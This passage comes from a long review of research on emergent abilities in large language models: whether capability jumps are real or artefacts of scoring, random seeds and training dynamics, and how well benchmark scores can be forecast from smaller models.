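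One example is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-bench, in which a model adds and subtracts three-digit numbers and multiplies two-digit ones. The smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores began to rise at 13 billion parameters. For Google's LaMDA models, scores began to rise only at 68 billion.

Another example is the MMLU exam questions, which have four options each, so guessing earns 25 per cent. In the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla series, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. The full-sized Gopher (280 billion parameters) and Chinchilla (70 billion) scored 60 per cent or more. Wei and colleagues thought this might mean that a model needs a certain scale before it can answer questions across many fields from memory.

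Their list gives the model size at which each of 22 abilities and prompting techniques appeared. One technique, writing out the steps of eight-digit addition, began to help at 40 million parameters. The other 21 entries appeared between 6 billion and 540 billion parameters, in the lower part of the intermediate range. Taken at face value, the list is the best evidence that models in this range have distinct abilities.

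One entry shows why people took the list seriously. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested a different kind of model. Google then enlarged its PaLM model from 62 to 540 billion parameters without making that kind of change, and the larger version scored well above chance.

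But Wei and colleagues stress that the sizes in the list are not fixed properties of the abilities. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where two larger models, a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, did not, perhaps because Google had given PaLM better training data. They also note that the word "emergent" has many meanings. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers apply it to any ability nobody trained for, such as reasoning by analogy, whether or not it arrived suddenly. The dispute is about sudden abilities, because one that grows steadily is no obstacle to forecasting, even if nobody trained for it.

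### All-or-nothing scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers score tests. Many tests give no credit for a nearly right answer. If an answer is 30 tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^30.

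| Chance that each token is right (p) | Wrong tokens in 30, on average | Chance that a 30-token answer is fully right | Chance that a 5-token answer is fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.95 |

From top to bottom, the model makes steadily fewer mistakes. But if only perfect 30-token answers count, it appears unable to do the task at all at first, and later succeeds three times in four. With five-token answers, the success rate rises much more gradually for the same improvement in p.

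Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to size through the scaling laws. If the loss per token falls smoothly as a model grows, then p, the probability of getting a token right, rises smoothly too, because it equals the exponential of minus the loss. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is roughly p^L, so it stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then rises sharply. They admit that real errors are not independent, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

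They tested the idea with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the four GPT-3 models that the public could query in March 2023, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When they marked answers right or wrong, scores on the longer answers jumped. When they instead counted how many tokens needed changing to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with size.

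Asking more questions also helped. A test with 100 questions can't distinguish a model that is right once in a thousand attempts from one that is never right. With enough questions, even the smallest of the four models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-bench. More than 92 per cent of them appeared under two of the benchmark's 39 preferred measures. The first requires the output to match the target exactly, and the second gives a point only if the model rates the correct option highest. When they replaced the second measure with the Brier score for LaMDA, which depends on the probability the model gave each option, the jumps disappeared.

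The researchers also produced jumps deliberately. Small image-recognition networks improved smoothly with size, but when the researchers gave credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. Chance may also explain some of the published cases. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 families of models, which makes nearly 90,000 combinations (the paper says a million), and a few would show a jump by chance.

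All this seriously weakens the 2022 list, but it does less to weaken the idea that an ability can improve very fast over a particular range of sizes. For example, Ganguli and colleagues reported that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 per cent between 13 and 175 billion parameters. By Schaeffer's formula, the loss on the answer fell about elevenfold, however many tokens an answer has. Under the 2020 power law, the average loss on all text falls by only 18 per cent over the same range. Finer scoring shows a gradual improvement in addition instead of a jump, but that improvement is still far faster than the one in overall loss.

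Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The paper is more cautious. It says that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and explicitly does not rule out real ones in language models. None of its four models falls between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so a line drawn across that gap could easily miss a jump.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail measure but grows steadily under a finer one. The finer measure is clearly better for forecasting progress, but it may not be better for someone using the model. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. Usefulness can therefore jump at some size even if the underlying skill grew gradually, which is a reason to test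 models at that size.

### Thresholds that finer scoring does not remove

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell in small models whose scores had not yet risen. But they did not think the lack of partial credit could fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer that could be slightly wrong. Quanta Magazine reported similar doubts from other scientists after the mirage paper came out.

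Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether scores still jump when plotted against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models with the same network design on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The other 28 had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on at most 500 billion tokens. On 12 sets of test questions, models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

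Scores on eight of the 12 sets rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four sets were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. The models did no better than chance on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval by the probability each model gave to the correct option, a continuous measure, and the threshold remained.

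Du and colleagues propose to redefine emergence accordingly, so that an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. By this definition, an ability doesn't emerge at a particular size. The 6-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the threshold, but no model of that size trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer did. They also cite Meta's LLaMA, whose 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less than a tenth of the parameters because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

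They found that the line bends, with scores climbing gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. This still makes forecasting hard, because forecasters learn nothing from the flat part. The 2.2 figure applies only to their own text and tokens, so it can't be put into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to find the matching parameter count. Their check on LLaMA models of 7 to 65 billion parameters supported the link between loss and scores, but it covered question answering and common sense, not the exams and mathematics where the threshold had appeared.

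Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that a score can stay flat while the loss falls because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. They ran 56 models on the 14,042 questions in MMLU and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. They rated a question as harder if the weaker models had given less probability to the correct option.

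As compute increased, models got worse on the hardest questions before improving, while on the easiest questions they improved, got worse, then improved again. These trends roughly offset each other, so overall performance stayed flat. It rose sharply at about the point where performance on the easiest questions began to improve for the second time.

One of the hard questions asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat *doesn't* flow. The correct option is from cold to hot without external energy. Models below about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave this option an average probability of 18 per cent, the lowest of the four. They gave 29 per cent to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but can't yet handle the negation will do worse here than one that guesses, and a further improvement will look like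 a sudden recovery.

Wu and Lo found the same opposing trends on five BIG-bench tasks. They don't attribute every sudden rise to scoring, either. Under their continuous measure, the rise on a Persian question-answering task became smooth, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

But some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. If a group consists of questions that small models get confidently wrong, scores on it must fall as models go from hedging to confidence, and can only recover afterwards. Wu and Lo also used the pattern to forecast the rise in scores from the results of models below the threshold, and did better than a standard S-shaped curve on three tasks. However, they chose the shapes of their fitted curves after seeing the data, so this was an easier test than a real forecast.

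### Luck in training

A weakness of all these graphs is that each point usually represents a single model, because large models are expensive to train. Every training run begins with a random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the parameters and often the order of the training text. A different seed produces a different model, and hardly anyone had checked how much these models differ.

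Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, checked this with small networks, which take little enough compute to train hundreds of times. In one experiment, they trained 200 networks of each size, each with a different random seed, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the networks wrote their answers backwards and had markers for the position of each digit.

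At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others couldn't, with few in between. As the networks grew, the proportion that got more than 20 per cent of the sums right increased gradually, and so did the average score of those that succeeded. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain size. Someone who trains one model per size will tend to see something close to the most common result, and will report a jump.

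Whether a skill seems to appear as models grow can depend a lot on luck. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30 per cent of runs learn a skill at one size and 70 per cent learn it at the next size up. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 49 per cent chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. The chance that both succeed or both fail is 42 per cent, and the chance that only the smaller model succeeds, so that the skill seems to vanish with size, is 9 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that some seeds gave smooth curves and others gave sudden ones on the same task.

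The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so the split was not an artefact of marking sums right or wrong. This counts against the mirage account, in which sudden jumps should smooth out under better measures. The split also counts against reading Wei's list as a set of minimum sizes, since some networks learned to add long numbers at sizes where most failed.

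Some abilities do require a minimum size, but it can be much lower than the size at which the ability appears in a typical run. No single-layer network learned the addition task, however wide, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that also requires a minimum number of layers, and presents it as a counterexample to the mirage argument.

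Training language models from scratch 80 times was too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and made 80 versions of each by randomizing its top part with different seeds. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10 per cent MMLU in the mixture, the 80 smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored 25 per cent or more. All 80 larger models scored around or above 25 per cent. The smaller models still formed separate clusters when measured by loss, and the clustering was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

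A score near zero on a four-option test is much worse than guessing. These models had not learned to answer by choosing one of the options. Zhao and colleagues, following earlier research, think that learning this format drives the sudden rise on MMLU. Wei and colleagues considered a much more exciting interpretation, in which large models cross a threshold of knowledge. However, partly scrambled models are an imperfect substitute for fresh ones, and the experiment shows only that learning the format *can* produce a jump.

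In another experiment, small language models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a cruder rule based on word order. Three-layer networks were inconsistent and got about 70 per cent of the test sentences right. Six-layer networks were more consistent. Most runs scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule perfectly.

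### What changes inside a model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point in training at which individual models acquire a skill. It uses Pythia, a public collection of language models whose developers saved copies (checkpoints) throughout training. The study covers models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. Each run has 154 checkpoints, most of them 1,000 training steps apart, ending at step 143,000.

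The skills were simple, and a single prompt tested each one:

- copying, where the prompt lists the numbers up to 9, starts the list again and stops at 8
- repeating a pair, where the first half of a word that appeared earlier ("atten-") comes up again and the model has to supply "tion"
- continuing a numbered list
- working out who receives something in a sentence about Mary and John

A model had the skill if the token it rated most likely was the correct one.

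All ten models with 160 million parameters learned the copying task, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some training runs learned it and others had not by the end of training. The successful runs learned it at widely varying points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The Mary-and-John task was harder, and models of around 124 million parameters mostly failed it.

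These results explain how a sudden gain during training can look like a sudden gain with size. The models in a series usually train for the same number of steps. If larger models learn a skill sooner on average, most of the large ones will have it when training stops and many of the small ones will not. On a graph of final scores, the skill then seems to appear with size, although a small model might also have learned it with a luckier random seed or a longer run.

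Baherwani and colleagues also plotted the probability each model gave to the correct token. It stayed very low for most of the run, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. This is a continuous measure of a single token, so neither a pass mark nor the p^30 effect can explain the jump.

The evidence for a sudden change is good, but it doesn't rule out a slow build-up beforehand. In Pythia's training setup, 1,000 steps cover about 2 billion tokens of text, so a change that looks abrupt could have happened gradually between checkpoints. A graph of probability can also hide early progress. If a token's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss on that token would halve, but the line would still look flat.

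To find the cause, the researchers looked at attention. Pythia models, like almost all large language models, are transformers. When a transformer predicts the next token, components called attention heads determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The weights a head gives to the earlier tokens are its attention pattern.

Baherwani and colleagues took the first checkpoint at which a model had the skill and the one just before it, and gave both the same prompt. They recorded the attention pattern of one head in the later checkpoint, then ran the earlier checkpoint with that head using the recorded pattern and everything else unchanged. They repeated this for each head, picked the 16 whose patterns most raised the probability of the correct token, and ran the earlier checkpoint with all 16 patterns at once.

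After the transplant, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one could. No single head was responsible, and transplanting more heads had a larger effect. Two attention patterns mattered for copying. In one, each token attends to the token just before it, and in the other, the model attends to the matching place in the first copy of the list. One checkpoint earlier, the same heads spread their attention roughly evenly. Apparently the earlier model could already use the information once its heads attended to the right place.

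The researchers picked the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested, so the heads might matter only for that prompt. A comparison across prompts helps address this concern. In the 410-million-parameter models, the top-16 lists for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, against 5 per cent for lists drawn at random. The comparison also showed that a given model learns to copy different strings at different training steps. An average over many prompts, which is what most benchmarks report, would therefore rise more gradually than the score on any single prompt.

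Baherwani and colleagues built an artificial task to study why attention patterns are learned so suddenly. A network reads 16 random bits and has to produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd number of ones. The loss stayed flat for long periods and then fell in steps. At the step they examined closely, two attention heads had just learned to attend to the three input bits that mattered for one of the outputs.

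Learning is slow because the network has to search for the correct bits. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards those bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once. There are 560 ways to pick three bits out of 16 and 4,960 ways to pick three out of 32, and networks with 32 input bits made almost no progress in 10,000 steps except on the simplest patterns. A partly correct guess may give the network very little useful information, so performance doesn't improve until a head finds the right combination.

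Adding heads helped consistently. The researchers think each head searches separately, so more heads are more likely to find the pattern early, which would explain why larger models are quicker and more reliable. However, extra layers didn't help on the bit task, and very deep networks failed it completely. A wide network and a deep one can have the same parameter count, which is another reason not to expect a skill to appear at a fixed count.

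### Many small jumps and a smooth total

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose an explanation for how the loss could fall smoothly even if skills arrive in jumps. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in many separate pieces, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some pieces help with a large share of all tokens, while others are rarely needed. Models learn the most frequently used pieces first, because those reduce the loss the most.

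The power law then follows from a short calculation, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also summarises. The kth most used skill is assumed to be needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). A model that has learned the n most used skills still does badly on tokens that need any of the others. The frequencies of those other skills add up to a total proportional to 1/n^α. If the number of skills a model can hold is proportional to its number of parameters N, the reducible loss is proportional to 1/N^α, the form that the scaling laws take.

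Suppose α is 0.34, the exponent for parameters in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. The thousandth skill is then needed about 480 times less often than the tenth. A model that went from 1,000 skills to 2,000 would make a thousand separate jumps, but together these would cut the reducible loss by only about a fifth, so no single jump would be visible in the total loss. The theory resembles gwern's account of a text predictor learning ever subtler patterns, but is quantitative.

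The theory also suggests why the ability to do a complicated task might appear all at once. If the task needs several skills, a model can't do it until it has all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a very interesting hypothesis, and accept that some abilities might really appear abruptly while others only seem to.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed the theory's predictions on toy datasets. In real language models, they grouped the models' predictions into skills by how each one would change the parameters, and tentatively found that the frequencies of these skills roughly follow the power law the theory requires. One of these skills was continuing a numbered list, and Baherwani and colleagues later confirmed that Pythia models learn it abruptly.

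Other theorists accept that models learn separate skills but question whether they learn each one suddenly. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of skills from more basic assumptions, but its model suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that Michaud and colleagues' theory predicts the effect of model size on loss well but usually underestimates the effect of longer training. Michaud and colleagues have therefore shown that sudden skills are compatible with a smooth loss, but not that large language models actually improve this way.

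### From small models to the intermediate range

Most of the controlled evidence comes from models far smaller than those in dispute. The largest Pythia model in Baherwani's study has 410 million parameters, which is less than half the lower limit of the intermediate range and about 1/2,400 of a trillion. Zhao's addition networks each fit on a single graphics processor, and only the larger of the two Qwen models reaches a billion parameters. Du and colleagues went up to 32 billion, but with only one run at that size. Above that, the evidence is mainly of the sort Wei and colleagues collected, from single runs at a few widely spaced sizes, with different training data in each series.

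The obvious obstacle to studying random seeds in larger models is compute. Training one dense trillion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter takes roughly 170,000 times as much compute as training the 410-million-parameter Pythia, and the study would need at least ten such models.

Baherwani and colleagues say they don't know whether their findings apply to larger models or to more sophisticated abilities. Copying a list is a very simple skill, while planning a long project presumably draws on many skills. The ability to plan might grow smoothly if each new skill helps a little, or appear suddenly if one missing skill ruins the result. We can't tell which from the small models. As of October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

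Even so, the small models give us reason to expect sudden changes in narrow skills above a billion parameters, since nothing in the proposed mechanism depends on that figure. This supports the case that Steinhardt and Ganguli and colleagues make. However, the jumps most likely to be real are small ones that benchmark averages hide, and the objection about scoring applies most strongly to the dramatic jumps that first drew attention.

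The evidence counts against the idea that models pass through stages, each at a particular parameter count. A stage would require many skills to appear at about the same size. In the seed experiments, even a single skill appears at different times in models that are identical apart from their seeds. The closest thing to a stage is Du and colleagues' finding that scores on four different tests began to improve at the same loss, but that stage is defined by loss, which models of quite different sizes can reach.

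It also follows that one model's failure is weak evidence about what other models of its size can do. If a 100-billion-parameter model can't do something, a model of the same size might succeed with a different random seed, more training text or a better prompt. This matters mainly when the skill is dangerous. A developer who tests a single model and doesn't find the skill should be slow to conclude that models of that size are safe.

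Researchers could get better evidence from within this range without training a trillion-parameter model. They could train models from several random seeds at each of a few sizes between 1 and 30 billion parameters, then test them on enough questions to detect rare successes, scoring them on probabilities as well as right answers. This would show whether runs still split between success and failure at these sizes or nearly all succeed.

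## Can a larger model's abilities be predicted from smaller ones?

A company that goes straight from small models to a very large one has to commit the money before it has seen anything like the resulting model. How much it can predict depends on the measure. The loss is the easiest to forecast, an average score over many tasks is harder, and the score on one particular task is harder still. People often need the forecast for a particular task. For example, a safety team may want to know whether a model will be able to write malware, which they can't learn from even a good forecast of its average exam score.

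### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known forecasts are two that OpenAI made for GPT-4 from much smaller models trained in the same way. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes both but doesn't disclose GPT-4's size.

The first prediction was of GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own program code, which was not in the training data. The company fitted a power law with a floor, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute, to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the predicted value.

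The second prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, and was based on smaller models that had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, so a tenfold increase counts the same whether it is from 0.1% to 1% or from 10% to 100%. OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one OpenAI chose to plot, and almost as accurate for most of the others. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

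This was impressive, but it predicted reliability more than new abilities. The method only works on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts. It can therefore estimate how much more often GPT-4 will solve a problem that small models sometimes solve, but it gives no estimate for a problem they never solve.

OpenAI also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Among smaller models, the larger ones had done worse, so extrapolating from them would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

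### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

Many later forecasts work in two steps. A scaling law first predicts the large model's loss from its compute, or from its parameters and training tokens. A second curve, fitted to models that already exist, then converts the loss into a score. The usual choice is an S-shaped logistic curve:

accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here b is the score from guessing, a is how far the score can rise above b, L₀ is the loss at which half the rise has happened, and k sets how steep the rise is.

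A steeper curve magnifies errors from the first step. On a hypothetical test where guessing earns 25 per cent, a perfect model earns 100, and k is 10 per nat, most of the rise in score happens over less than half a nat. In the middle of that rise, an error of 0.02 nats in the predicted loss, which would be a good result for a scaling law, becomes an error of almost 4 points in the score.

The second step also introduces errors. Scores from the flat part at the bottom of the curve are almost useless for estimating L₀ or k. Two models with the same loss can also have different scores, because the loss is an average over all text and the test covers only some of it.

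*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to their dependence on how much probability a model gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. Predicting the probability of the right option is therefore not enough to predict the score. Suppose a model gives the right option 30 per cent. It is marked right if the other three options share the rest equally, at about 23 per cent each, but wrong if one of them gets 40 per cent.

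### Averages and single tasks

The natural way to test the two-step method is to predict the scores of the largest existing models using only smaller ones. David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) did this with 11 families of models in 36 sizes, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens, fitted S-curves relating loss to benchmark score using only the weaker models, and compared the curves with the stronger models' scores.

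The forecasts of average scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points when they extrapolated to ten times more compute than the data covered. The errors grew as the forecasts extended further beyond the data.

Individual tasks were less predictable. More than half could be forecast to within 10 per cent, and the forecasts were clearly better than a simple guess based on each task's average. But a few forecasts were very inaccurate, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. This is roughly what we should expect, because if some tasks improve sooner than forecast and others later, many of the errors cancel in the average. An accurate forecast of the average therefore doesn't help someone who cares about a particular task that improved early.

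The forecasts also depended on the weaker models already showing some progress, because a steep later rise was hard to predict when they all scored near the bottom. OpenAI's rule that every model must have solved every problem at least once is a strict version of this condition.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu and Cho of New York University, gives a less encouraging result. It reexamines an earlier study of 46 tasks and counts those where the score closely follows a straight line once the loss has been put through a simple transformation, such as an exponential. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, did. On some of the other 28, models got worse as their loss fell, or got better and then worse. On others, the scores were too noisy to use, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

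Lourie and colleagues also found that the trend can depend on seemingly harmless choices. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their losses on some common text, and no choice is obviously right. On HellaSwag, a test of picking sensible endings for everyday descriptions, models trained on two web collections followed the same curve when the common text was one of those collections. When the common text was computer code, one collection looked much better than the other. On a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the common text reversed which collection looked better.

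They then compared two studies that shared ten tasks, and three of the ten showed noticeably different trends. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study, apparently because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. That failure came from the experiment rather than the task, so the 39 per cent shouldn't be read as a fixed property of language tasks. Lourie and colleagues describe it as a finding about current practice.

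### A direct law for accuracy

In December 2025 a group at Apple reported much better results by leaving out the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted scores directly to compute. Their formula is

−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each benchmark. On tests where guessing earns points, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. The formula is close to the one OpenAI had used for HumanEval, though OpenAI averaged the logarithms over problems and Krajewski and colleagues take the logarithm of the average.

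Suppose, for example, that ten times the compute halves −log Q. Halving a logarithm means taking a square root, so a model that scores 1 per cent would score 10 per cent with ten times the compute, then 32, 56, 75 and 87 per cent with each further tenfold increase. The gains start small, grow and then shrink. A rule with two constants can therefore produce an S-shaped rise that looks like a sudden jump on an ordinary graph.

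The rule holds for a fixed number of training tokens per parameter, 20 in the main experiments. The researchers trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and code. They fitted the constants on runs of 3 × 10^18 to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The predictions were off by 2.0 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

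On the same models, the two-step method's errors averaged 4.4 to 4.7 points, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. Krajewski and colleagues blame errors that compound from one step to the next. They point to a science test on which the two-step curve fit the small models better than another direct formula did but still predicted the large ones poorly. On average, though, the two-step curves fit the small models less well than the direct ones did, so part of the problem may be that the two-step curves had the wrong shape.

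The test extrapolates across a smaller range of model sizes than the compute figure suggests. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so 6.7 times the compute means only 2.6 times the parameters. By the 6ND rule, the fit used models of roughly 160 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the performance of models of up to about 17 billion. The researchers also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because these were too noisy. This is reasonable, but it means that the law describes performance on a task only after it has started to improve.

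The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only dense models trained with one recipe, before any further training to follow instructions or reason. When they switched the training data to a plain collection of web text, the law still held for general questions, but scores on mathematics and code fell to the level of chance. Only 8 of the 12 benchmarks stayed more than 10 points above chance, so a forecaster using that text would have had nothing to extrapolate for the other four.

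### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Another way to handle irregular curves is to train a small neural network to do the forecasting instead of choosing a formula, as Hu, Pan and colleagues do in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). Three of the five authors, including Lourie, also wrote the paper with the 39 per cent figure.

The network has 19.5 million parameters. It learned from 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks at many points during training. It predicts a model's scores over the last 80 per cent of a new run from the model's scores over the first 20 per cent and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves.

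Hu and colleagues gave the logistic curves an advantage by supplying the model's true future loss. This assumed that the first of the two steps had gone perfectly, so the whole 3.56 points came from the second. About nine-tenths of the improvement came from replacing the fixed curve with a network that uses the model's earlier scores, and the rest came from the detailed probabilities.

The network was also fairly accurate on models unlike those it had learned from, including Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. The logistic curves' errors were about four times as large on these unfamiliar families as on familiar ones. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and the ranges that should have contained 80 per cent of the true scores contained 77.6 per cent. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per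 cent for the logistic curves.

However, this is the wrong kind of forecast for deciding whether to build a very large model, because it requires training that model part of the way first. A fifth of the training of a dense ten-trillion-parameter model, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 20 times the compute of an entire trillion-parameter run. The method is useful for stopping bad runs early, but it can't replace training intermediate-sized models.

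In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Arkil Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) try to forecast performance before scores visibly improve. They have a model read an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps when reading the solution, so these measures can improve while the score is still flat. Within training runs, the measures forecast later accuracy over an 18-fold range of compute with about half the error of other methods.

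The same measures can also compare finished models. Across 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, a ranking based on a combination of these measures had a correlation of 0.81 with the true order on unseen tasks. A ranking based on loss on ordinary web text had a correlation of only 0.36. This is further evidence that much of the difficulty is in the second step, predicting a particular skill from general loss.

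### Do the results conflict?

One group finds that most tasks don't scale predictably, and two others predict task scores to within 2 points. These findings mostly don't conflict, because the groups measured different things under different conditions.

A task can fit a trend line poorly and still be easy to forecast. If every model in a series guesses on a test with four options, the scores show no trend, and Lourie and colleagues would count the task as irregular, but a forecast of 25 per cent would be accurate. A small average error is therefore impressive only when the scores changed a lot. In Hu and colleagues' results on MMLU, the logistic curve had an error of 3.6 points, but predicting the average score of the training models gave an error of 3.9, so the curve barely improved the forecast.

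The experiments also differ in how much they hold fixed. For their main scaling law, Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, one mixture of text and one ratio of tokens to parameters, on well-known benchmarks where their models scored above chance. Lourie and colleagues drew on existing studies with several bodies of text and a wider range of tasks. Performance could therefore improve smoothly with scale under the first set of conditions and irregularly under the second.

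Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, show what happens when a forecast leaves its own family of models. They fitted a formula for accuracy, based on compute and the length of the prompt, to versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. It predicted the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to within about 3 points on arithmetic, common sense and translation. On common sense, however, it underestimated Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters by 26 points, and overestimated the version with 27 billion by 10. The model with the largest error was smaller than those in the fit, so distance up the curve can't be the explanation. Differences in training probably are. (Montgomery and colleagues describe their test models as spanning three orders of magnitude in compute, but the largest used only about 80 times as much as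 the smallest.)

The one real disagreement is whether to predict a model's loss first and then its scores from the loss, or to predict scores directly from compute. Lourie and colleagues note that many studies found scores easier to predict from loss than from compute, but Krajewski and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in the training recipe may explain this as well. When every model is trained in the same way, compute determines the loss quite closely, so the extra step only adds error. When models differ in their data or in how long they trained, compute predicts scores poorly, and using the loss corrects for some of the difference.

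So a developer that controls how all its models are built and trained has good reason to expect usable forecasts for somewhat larger models, on tasks where its small models have begun to succeed. An outsider comparing different companies' models has much less reason to expect usable forecasts.

### Bends beyond the data

All of these methods assume that the curve keeps its shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, studied what happens when it doesn't. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. They proposed a formula for several straight pieces joined by smooth bends, which they call breaks. With one bend it is

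y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as parameters, data or compute. The constant a sets the floor of the curve, b sets its height, and c₀ is the slope of the first piece. The bend comes at x = d and changes the slope by c₁. The constant f sets how gradual the bend is, and small values make it sharp.

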